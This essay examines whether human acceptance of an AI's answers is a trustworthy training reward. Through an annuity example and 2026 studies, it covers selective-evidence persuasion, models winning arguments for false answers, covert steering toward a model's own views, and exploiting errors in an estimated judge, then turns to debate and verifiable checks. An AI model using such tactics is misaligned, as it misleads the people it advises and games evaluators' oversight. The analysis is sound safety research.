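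A developer who uses the later view must also decide how much later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an AI's influence by the preferences a person has at a fixed later time, and acknowledges that choosing how to obtain that judgment involves value commitments. The teacher may regret the plain annuity if she learns at 70 that she is dying, or be very glad of it if she reaches 90 and has received about $355,000 for her $200,000. Neither reaction shows whether the advice was good when she got it.

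Asking annuity owners at 90 would also give biased results. Most women of 66 die before then, and the survivors are the ones for whom the contract paid off. Owners who died at 70 can't report that they would rather have left the money to their children. Simulated hindsight avoids this problem because the developer can show the teacher several possible futures before she decides, including an early death, in proportion to their probabilities in the mortality table. She would still have to imagine what each one would mean to her and her children.

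## When an explanation persuades without being correct

A developer who trains an AI on acceptance changes what acceptance measures, because the AI now gains from it. Its reward for answer $a$ with explanation $e$ is

$$r(q, a, e) = H_C(q, a, e)$$

This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right or the explanation is true. Training makes whatever behavior earned the reward more likely, so an AI can learn to mislead people without intending to.

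The harm this does depends on how often people accept wrong answers. If false explanations usually failed, honesty would be the AI's best strategy. But in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers after a one-sided explanation, and Hubinger agreed that in market making some false arguments might convince people more than any true one. Even an asker who makes no mistakes in reasoning is vulnerable.

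### Steering a careful asker

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and updates her beliefs correctly.

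Without an investigation she always acquits, and after a complete one she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with something in between, an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge calculates

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{points to guilt}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7} = 0.5$$

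This is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

An AI can do the same by choosing which evidence to gather and show. Suppose it tells the teacher that one insurer's annuity is the best deal, and she knows that such claims are true 30% of the time. The AI compares the annuity with some rivals and shows her the result. If the annuity really is the best, it comes first in any comparison. If it isn't, a comparison that leaves out enough rivals still puts it first three times in seven. Every quote is genuine, and the teacher knows how the AI picks the rivals. When the annuity comes first, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the best, and she accepts.

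| Evidence, for 100 such claims | She accepts | Accepted claims that are false | Her verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Comparison with the whole market | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Selective comparison | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The teacher accepts the AI's answers twice as often when it gives the selective comparison as when it gives the complete one, but with the selective comparison she is right no more often than if she had seen nothing and refused every time.

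She can protect herself somewhat by requiring more certainty. If she accepts a claim only when her confidence reaches $t$, and a share $p$ of the claims are true, with $p$ below $t$, the AI can get her to accept at most $p/t$ of the claims. With $p = 0.3$ and $t = 0.9$, that is about 33 claims in 100, of which about 3 are false. This threshold is sensible for a purchase she can't undo. But it implies that she considers a wrong acceptance nine times as bad as a missed bargain, so the 3 mistakes cancel out the benefit of the 30 bargains, and by her own measure she still gains nothing from the evidence.

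The trick works because the teacher can only answer yes or no. On average, evidence can't make a person who updates correctly more confident than she was before. After the selective comparison, the teacher is at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages 30%, where she began. If a developer rewarded the AI for her stated confidence instead of her yes or no, the AI would no longer gain from leaving rivals out. But it wouldn't gain from including them either, and the change wouldn't help askers who update badly.

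The example assumes that the AI commits to a way of picking the rivals before it sees their quotes, and to showing the result even when the annuity comes second. If it could see the quotes first, it could leave out every rival with a better one. A teacher who knew this would learn nothing from the comparison, so they would stay at 30% and refuse.

This assumption fits a trained AI better than a salesman, who can change tactics with each customer. Training settles how a model tends to gather evidence, and the same model then answers many people. The assumption that the asker knows the rule is less realistic. A teacher who mistook the short list for the whole market would accept whenever the annuity came first, so an AI that could always make it come first would always be accepted. The 60% limit therefore applies to an asker who understands how the AI selects its evidence, and most real askers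 are probably easier to persuade. The teacher could ask which insurers are missing, or consult a second adviser who would gain by naming them, which is part of the case for debate.

### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.5 a single goal, to get people to accept an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with the AI, for up to five minutes per question, and answered those five again.

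In the first four conversations, the AI argued for four right answers, four wrong ones or two of each, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's answer, on a question the student had been unsure about.

The AI won 79% of these final conversations. The share of students with the right answer fell from 51% before the conversations to 47% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

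In the final conversations, students came to accept 76% of the AI's true claims and 82% of its false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI was arguing for the truth in about half of these conversations, so accuracy would have risen if the truth had been easier to defend. An AI trying to get its answers accepted would have done no better here by being honest.

In three of the four experiments, some people met an assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations, and others met one that had been wrong in all four. The table shows how often each assistant won the final conversation.

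| Final question | Students learned the right answers along the way | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and were very sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had right and were very sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The ten-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, people became more careful, but on questions they were unsure about, students still adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer 61% of the time, even though they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7.

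The teacher's situation is closest to the second row. She is asking because she isn't sure, and she may not find out for twenty years whether the advice was good.

True claims did have an advantage under some conditions. When Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record couldn't explain the result, true claims did about 17 percentage points better than false ones among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point better among people who were 50% confident. The advantage came mainly from people who already had the right answer and kept it. Confidence is still an unreliable defense, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

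The fourth experiment, on questions people felt sure about, gave a better result. Participants talked to either GPT-5 or another participant acting as adviser, and accuracy on the final question rose from 50% to 61%. Human advisers won 65% of these conversations when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a smaller gap that was only marginally significant. This could mean that the truth's advantage shrinks as advisers become more persuasive, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

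Some false answers were hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, since the starter doubles once more by day ten. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day five, it gave up in about half of the conversations. Overall, the AI models gave up in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend the truth. GPT-5 never gave up, but the researchers had by then removed the sourdough question and other difficult ones.

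These experiments show how little protection a person's verdict offers when an AI is wrong and argues well. For a developer considering acceptance as a reward, that result is more relevant than how often chatbots mislead people in daily use, which the experiments don't measure. In daily use, the AI normally chooses its own answer and usually tries to get it right. Also, nobody paid the participants for accuracy, and most were students with no stake in the questions.

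### More reliance without more accuracy

An explanation can also have this effect when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right between two thirds and three quarters of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

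The neutral style of explanation most clearly increased how often people followed the AI. The effect tapered off with the most persuasive style, although the researchers had expected it to grow as the explanations became more persuasive. No style made a significant difference to accuracy.

Following an AI that is usually right should normally help. If it is right 70% of the time, and people follow its right predictions $x$ percentage points more often and its wrong ones $y$ points more often, their accuracy changes by

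$$0.7x - 0.3y$$

For accuracy to stay exactly the same, reliance on wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as reliance on correct ones. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. But if both kinds of reliance had risen by five percentage points, accuracy would have improved by only two, which is easy to miss. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from the explanations than against a small one.

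They also suggest that an AI rewarded for acceptance would have settled on the neutral style here, because that style worked best. An asker who watches for a pushy tone could therefore miss the explanations most likely to sway her.

One reason may be that people look less closely at what they are judging when they have an explanation to read. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested this with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who draw up shift plans. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggested changes to a plan, once with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

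With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people felt less need to check the plan themselves. Part of the change may reflect the time it takes to read the explanations.

Participants accepted about as many suggestions with explanations as without, averaging 4.50 and 4.44 out of six, and their confidence barely changed. The study shows a change in attention, but the researchers didn't report whether people accepted the better suggestions, so we can't tell whether decisions got worse. With only 16 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect on acceptance.

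### When the evidence is within reach

A larger experiment on fact-checking is more encouraging. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. The AI was right about half of them. Participants could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty restated in words.

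People used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. They said the explanation influenced their decision in 55.5% of cases when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. So they seem to have relied on explanations somewhat selectively.

But these figures for explanation use are self-reported and include the group that saw only a restatement, so comparing the groups shows more clearly what the explanations contributed. The gap between right and wrong verdicts was about 37 points without a real explanation, 37 with reasons for the verdict and 39 with reasons for the uncertainty. The explanations did no visible harm, but they didn't make people any better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

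The documents probably did more. Participants named them as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and only three people never opened one. Since every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how people would have managed without them. But explanations reduced the checking. Of the people without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

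Warren and colleagues chose the documents themselves and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. An AI that seeks acceptance might choose the documents itself, as in the annuity comparison. The teacher would then be reading genuine quotes that the AI had selected for their effect on her. Being able to check the evidence helps most when someone other than the AI chooses it.

### Advice that leans the AI's way

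On questions without an answer key, such as whether the refund is worth $46 a month, an explanation can still persuade the teacher to replace her own preference with the AI's. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Advising or Convincing?* by asking six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI.

The researchers first made each model pick a side. In new conversations, they then posed as a user who leaned one way or the other. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the sign so that a positive score meant support for the model's own side. If $s_1$ is the score when the user agrees with the model and $s_2$ the score when the user disagrees, then

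$$m = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

Here $m$ measures how far the reply follows the model's own view, and $d$ how far it follows the user's. Suppose a model favors the plain annuity. If its reply scores 3 when the teacher leans toward buying and 1 when she leans against, then $m = 2$ and $d = 1$. The reply recommends the annuity in both cases, but more strongly when she leans toward buying.

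All six models could argue either side of a question on request, with almost no trace of their own view. When the user wanted help thinking through a public policy question, three models mostly followed the side the user already leaned toward, one pushed its own view, and the other two gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six pushed their own views much harder on moral questions than on policy.

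The pull was often hard to see. When the user was considering a question someone else had raised, the models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if they disagreed with it and in 16% if they agreed. In 85% of these critical replies, the model never said it had its own view.

Pradhan and colleagues could also examine the internal activity of three of the models. One of these followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet the researchers could tell from its internal activity, with 88% accuracy, which side it would have picked on its own. Pushing that activity toward the opposite side reversed the advice in two of the three models, which is good evidence that those models' own views had helped produce it.

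The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether what the models wrote changed anyone's mind. Users may also be harder to persuade on moral questions than on the physics puzzles that Jones and colleagues used. But if the teacher does come to share the AI's preference, an acceptance standard gives the AI full credit, even if she thinks she is hearing a neutral summary. An AI can also earn acceptance by repeating the view she already leans toward. This is probably easier than changing her mind, so training on acceptance may lead an AI to agree with users more than it steers them. That agreement would make her more confident in her view without testing it.

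Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position is shaping the advice. They don't expect this to remove the influence, but the user would at least know about it. Judging answers by acceptance gives an AI no incentive to disclose it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that seem plausible to people from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output, and notes that a persuasive explanation may not be faithful. Even a faithful explanation can support a wrong answer if it describes bad reasoning.

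### Whether the idealized judge escapes

No explanation can mislead a judge who already knows every relevant fact. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, such a judge would convict exactly the 30% of defendants who are guilty, whatever the prosecutor investigated. Perfect reasoning is not enough without that knowledge, because the judge they describe reasons perfectly and still convicts twice as many people as she should.

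Less idealized judges can therefore still be misled. Christiano's rater, for example, knows everything the AI knows, so the AI can't hide a quote it has already seen. But it can avoid looking for quotes that might count against its recommendation.

Even a fully informed judge wouldn't protect the teacher in practice, because the developer has to train the AI on an estimate of the verdict, perhaps from a model that has learned to imitate pension advisers. Those advisers read explanations and may have preferred the ones that sounded thorough. The true verdict is $H^*(q, a)$, but the estimate is likely to be

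$$\hat{H}^*(q, a, e)$$

The explanation can now affect the reward again, and the AI can profit from any explanation that the estimate overrates.

A small error rate doesn't prevent this if the AI can search for the errors. Suppose the estimate wrongly approves 2% of the ways to present a certain bad answer. A single attempt will probably fail. If the AI tries $n$ versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

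$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

This is about 18% for ten versions and 87% for a hundred. Real errors tend to cluster, so some bad answers would get through easily and others would never get through. But training makes many attempts and reinforces the ones that succeed, so an estimate that was accurate on ordinary answers can be much less accurate on answers from an AI trained against it.

A defender of the idealized judge can reply that if an answer passes only because the estimate of the judge's verdict is wrong, the AI has at least failed by the developer's own standard, and the developer has a reason to correct the estimate. Under an acceptance standard, an AI that fools the teacher has done what the developer asked.

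The defender can also reply that the developer can test the estimate without an answer key. If the estimate approves an answer after one explanation and rejects it after another, as with the two descriptions in the annuity survey, one of those verdicts must be wrong. The developer can look for such reversals and train the estimate to avoid them, or show it only the answer, without an explanation. Using several estimates helps too. If three estimates each make independent errors 2% of the time and all three must approve, a hundred attempts to get a wrong answer approved have less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once. In practice the estimates would share many errors, especially if they all learned from the same advisers. An estimate that consistently undervalues what the teacher's children would inherit would also pass the test for reversals.

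The best defense of actual endorsement is that a developer can change the conditions under which the asker decides and measure the result, which nobody can do with an idealized judge. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback reduced the always-wrong assistant's success from 48% to 21% on questions people had been sure about. A developer could give askers similar feedback by testing the AI on questions with answer keys and showing them its record.

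A good record can also be dangerous, however. When the assistant had been right four times and then argued for a false answer on a question the student was unsure about, it won 96% of 24 conversations. A record on factual questions is also little evidence of whether to trust the AI on the $46, where the teacher's main protection is that she can say no. If an estimated judge gives her children's inheritance the wrong weight, only the teacher is likely to notice, and only if the AI hasn't already talked her into the same mistake.

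## Explanations the asker can check

An asker's acceptance is good evidence that an answer is right only if she would probably have refused a wrong one. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a one-sided explanation accepted 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Dividing one rate by the other gives the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.75}{0.58} \approx 1.3$$

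If half the answers are right, as in that experiment, an acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only about 56%.

A developer who wants stronger evidence needs two guarantees, which computer scientists call soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the asker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $\delta$, whatever explanation the AI gives. A bound that covered only typical explanations wouldn't be enough, because training reinforces whichever explanations people accept. Completeness means that the asker accepts a right answer with probability at least $1 - \gamma$ if the AI explains it honestly. Neither guarantee is enough alone, because an asker could meet the first by refusing every answer and the second by accepting every answer. With $\delta = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 10\%$, the asker is at least $0.90 / 0.05 = 18$ times as likely to accept a right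 answer, honestly explained, as a wrong one, and an acceptance raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to about 95%.

### Accepting only after enough checks

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person questioning a language model can have both guarantees. In an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier that can do far less computation. The verifier is normally an algorithm that makes no mistakes, but here it is a person, who can misread a result or get tired.

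The person checks details of the explanation rather than judging it as a whole. She keeps a running score, called the evidence value, which starts at 1.

1. She fixes the claim under review. If the AI revises its answer, the review starts again.
2. She picks something to check, and the AI supplies the details she needs.
3. She carries out the check. If it fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she multiplies the evidence value by $1/\bar{q}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the highest probability that a false claim passes this check.
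5. She accepts once the evidence value reaches $1/\delta$. If she runs out of time first, she rejects.

She can also ask the AI to clarify something, but the reply adds nothing to the evidence value, however convincing it sounds.

The value of $\bar{q}$ depends on both the check and the person. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes when she does the check correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that she does it correctly. Then

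$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

This formula assumes the worst about her mistakes, because it treats every botched check of a false claim as a pass.

By the first theorem, she accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, no matter how the AI adapts its answers to her questions. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence value by $1/\bar{q}$ with probability at most $\bar{q}$, and otherwise ends the review with a value of zero, so the value doesn't grow on average. If $\delta$ is 5%, the value must rise from 1 to 20 before she accepts, and a value that doesn't grow on average can do that at most one time in 20.

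The second theorem concerns true claims. If $a$ is the lowest probability that an honest AI supplies what a check needs, and $K$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, she accepts a true claim with probability at least

$$(a\,c)^K$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are the same for every check. If they vary, the bound is the product of their values over all $K$ checks.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

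- The claim is definitely true or definitely false.
- No reply from the AI can push the chance that a false claim passes a correct check above $q$.
- The person does each check correctly with probability at least $c$, even if the AI lays out accurate details in a confusing way. An average success rate across many people isn't enough.
- For the second theorem, the AI is honest and a true claim never fails a check that both sides carry out properly. The person also has time for all $K$ checks.

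The checks don't have to be independent of one another, and nobody needs to know how the AI works inside. But the theorems don't supply values for $q$, $c$ and $a$, so whoever designs the review has to justify them for the task. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people can perform such checks reliably.

### Testing a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a quick random test for whether someone has done it correctly, which Zhang and colleagues use as their example. Suppose an AI claims that $AB = C$, where

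$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 10 & 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right number in $C$ should be 12. To test whether $AB = C$, the person flips a coin for each column of $C$ and writes down the results as a list $t$ of zeros and ones. She multiplies $B$ by $t$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares the final product with $Ct$. If $C$ is right, the two always match.

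| Coin flips $t$ | $A(Bt)$ | $Ct$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fail |

The mistake is in the second column, so the test detects it whenever the second coin gives a 1. The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If a number in $C$ is wrong and every coin except the one for its column stays fixed, turning that coin over changes the difference between the two sides, so they can match for at most one of the coin's two values. A wrong product therefore passes at most half the time. The AI can't improve its chances, because the person flips the coins after the AI has committed to $C$.

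Multiplying two matrices with 20 rows and 20 columns directly takes 15,600 additions and multiplications. One check of the product takes 2,340, so ten checks take longer than the multiplication. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying directly takes about 2 billion operations and ten checks take about 60 million.

Now suppose the person misreads 2% of the results, and the AI always supplies the numbers she needs. Then $q = 0.5$, $c = 0.98$ and $a = 1$, so

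$$\bar{q} = 1 - 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.51$$

If she accepts a claim only after $n$ passed checks, she accepts a false claim with probability at most $0.51^n$ and a true one with probability at least $0.98^n$.

| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |

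If a misreading reversed the result of a check instead of always favoring a false claim, the limit on the chance of accepting such a claim would be slightly lower, at 3.1% for five checks and 0.1% for ten.

Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If the developer wants the person to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, the person must use exactly five checks. If the AI supplied usable numbers 99% of the time instead of always, the person would accept a true claim only 86% of the time with five checks, and no number of checks would guarantee both targets.

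The person can reduce this trade-off by rereading any result that seems to fail and rejecting only if it fails again. If her misreadings are independent, she would accept a true claim 99.6% of the time even after ten checks, while the limit on false acceptance would rise only from 0.12% to 0.14%. Rereading helps much less if she makes the same mistake twice, for instance because the AI has laid out the numbers confusingly.

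One big check can be better than several small ones. For 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who does the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, and so accepts a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a person who does five random checks accepts a false claim at most 3.3% of the time. But if the whole multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, its false acceptance rate is only 3.4%, and the person accepts more true claims than with the five checks. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer for real people.

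### When random checks reveal little

Freivalds' test works well because a single wrong number makes at least half of the possible checks fail. Many mistakes are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If one requirement fails, checking a requirement at random has only a 1% chance of landing on it. A person who does 90% of her checks correctly would need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, and she would almost certainly reject a good schedule long before that. It makes more sense for her to check each of the 100 requirements once.

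The teacher would have the same difficulty with the claim that no insurer offers a better annuity. Suppose there are 20 insurers and one of them pays more. If she looked up insurers at random, and could look up the same one twice, she would need 59 lookups to bring her chance of wrongly accepting the claim below 5%. She should instead look up each of the 20 once. She also needs a complete list from someone other than the AI, because an AI that left out the better insurer would pass every check against its own list.

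In the version by Zhang and colleagues, a person can reserve a fixed share of her checks for random draws and use the rest to follow up anything suspicious. Only the random checks count toward the evidence value, because the AI's replies might steer her other questions toward parts of the explanation that have no problems.

Without known limits on error, questioning an AI can be much less dependable. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer and a weaker Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the challenger accepted 67% of the right initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without change. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence of correctness. The challenger could ask any question, but it may have lacked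 the knowledge to identify which claims needed checking.

### Two advisers instead of one

Most questions have nothing like Freivalds' test. Another way to find a useful check is debate, in which a second AI gains by pointing out errors in the first one's answer. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. They often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right about half the time.

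Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both set-ups on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half who were skeptical. GPT-4o played the advisers, which could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. The judges completed 448 sessions with each set-up.

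*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger set of experiments. They covered scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each person judged only one question, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers.

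| Experiment | Set-up | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 result is fairly reliable. People were 10 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, with a margin of error of about 6 points if we treat the sessions as independent. The true margin is probably wider, because each person judged several claims. Most of the advantage came from people with mainstream views, who did 15 points better with debate. Among skeptics, the advantage was under 5 points and could be due to chance.

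Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures also show why consultancy did badly. When the consultant argued against an answer the judge already had right, about half of the judges abandoned it. Overall, judges accepted 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of the wrong ones. That ratio of 1.3 is the same as for one-sided explanations in the exam experiment. In the debates, they chose the right side 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a ratio of 2.3. This is better, but far below the 18 that a developer would get if 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones were accepted.

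The larger gain in the 2026 experiment is less certain. The percentages suggest that the debate group had 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. That rise probably isn't due to chance alone, but the group started well below 50%, so judges who dropped their false beliefs and guessed would also have improved. The final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, since its margin of error is about 10 points. The consultancy group, which seems to have had 80 judges, finished 9 points lower, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

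Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when small groups of judges voted and confident members' votes counted for more. A developer testing an AI could use such a vote, but the teacher has to make her own decision. Replacing the people with AI judges had mixed effects. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

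Both experiments compared debate with an adviser who was wrong about half the time. A real AI may be right much more often, and then it is harder to do better than by agreeing with it. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues on law, medicine and Lojban, reading arguments for both answers made people less ready to adopt the AI's answer. People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't, but the AI was right 75% of the time.

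In their second experiment, half of the freelancers received a list of things to check, written by the AI, before they researched its answer online. Subject experts thought that whenever the answer was wrong, at least one item was likely to point a non-expert toward the truth. Yet the people with the list were no more accurate than those without it. A good suggestion may not help if the person doesn't know which suggestion matters or can't interpret what she finds.

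Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic does help, using AI models in every role. A stronger model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged it. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so neither debater had to argue against its own assessment. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

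In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if the critic named an input on which a program fails, the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated its objections without checking them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. One remark that the annuity payments stop at death, with the contract page to check, could help the teacher more than a long argument between two advisers.

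### Letting a machine check

A computer can do some checks far more reliably than a person. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write a mathematical statement with its proof, and a program verifies every step. A set of slides titled *Lean* describes Lean's core as small and trusted, and notes that other programs can check the same proofs independently. If the core works properly, no proof of a false statement will pass, so one check is enough no matter who wrote the proof or how hard it is to follow.

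In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the proof has 13 million lines. Reading one line a second without a break would take 150 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to write such a proof, instead compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it.

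On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a much wider range of results, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups and that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. For results without a Lean proof, readers still have to follow the argument themselves or rely on someone who can.

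Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the question. Claude wrote almost all of the Fermat proof, but Anthropic reports that humans wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. That line matters more to a reader than the other 13 million lines. If it had also required $c$ to be smaller than $a$, the theorem would have been trivial, because $a^n$ alone would be larger than $c^n$. Lean would have correctly accepted a short proof of it, but that proof would not have answered Fermat's question.

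Fermat's statement is famous and short, so many people can check it. The statement of a research problem may depend on dozens of technical definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

The checker can have faults too. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass (*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean now has a fix. Running a proof through several independent checkers reduces this risk, since a bogus proof would have to pass all of them.

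The teacher could face the same mismatch with simple arithmetic. Suppose she asks whether she will get her money back from the annuity. A program could verify that if she lives to 90, the payments will add up to more than $200,000. But whether she gets her money back depends on how long she lives, and the program has checked only the case where she reaches 90. She can notice this without following the calculation, but only if she reads what the program verified.

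### The annuity claim that has no test

The AI's advice to put all her savings into a plain annuity depends on several claims, and she can check most of them.

| Claim | What would expose a mistake |
|---|---|
| The annuity pays $1,232 a month for life | the insurer's written quote |
| The payments stop at her death | the contract |
| A cash refund would cost her $46 a month | quotes for both versions |
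| About 75% of women her age reach 80 | the mortality table |
| Protecting her children's inheritance isn't worth $46 a month | nothing |

Soundness can't apply to the $46, because nobody can say which answer is wrong without first deciding how much the inheritance should matter to her. Even if there is an independent fact about this, nobody has a test that a false answer would fail with a known probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude preferences and contested judgments from their guarantees.

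A debate could still help here, because an adviser arguing for the refund might mention something she had overlooked. But the debate experiments all measured success against known answers, so they can't show that hearing both sides would bring her closer to the right view of the $46, or what being closer would mean.

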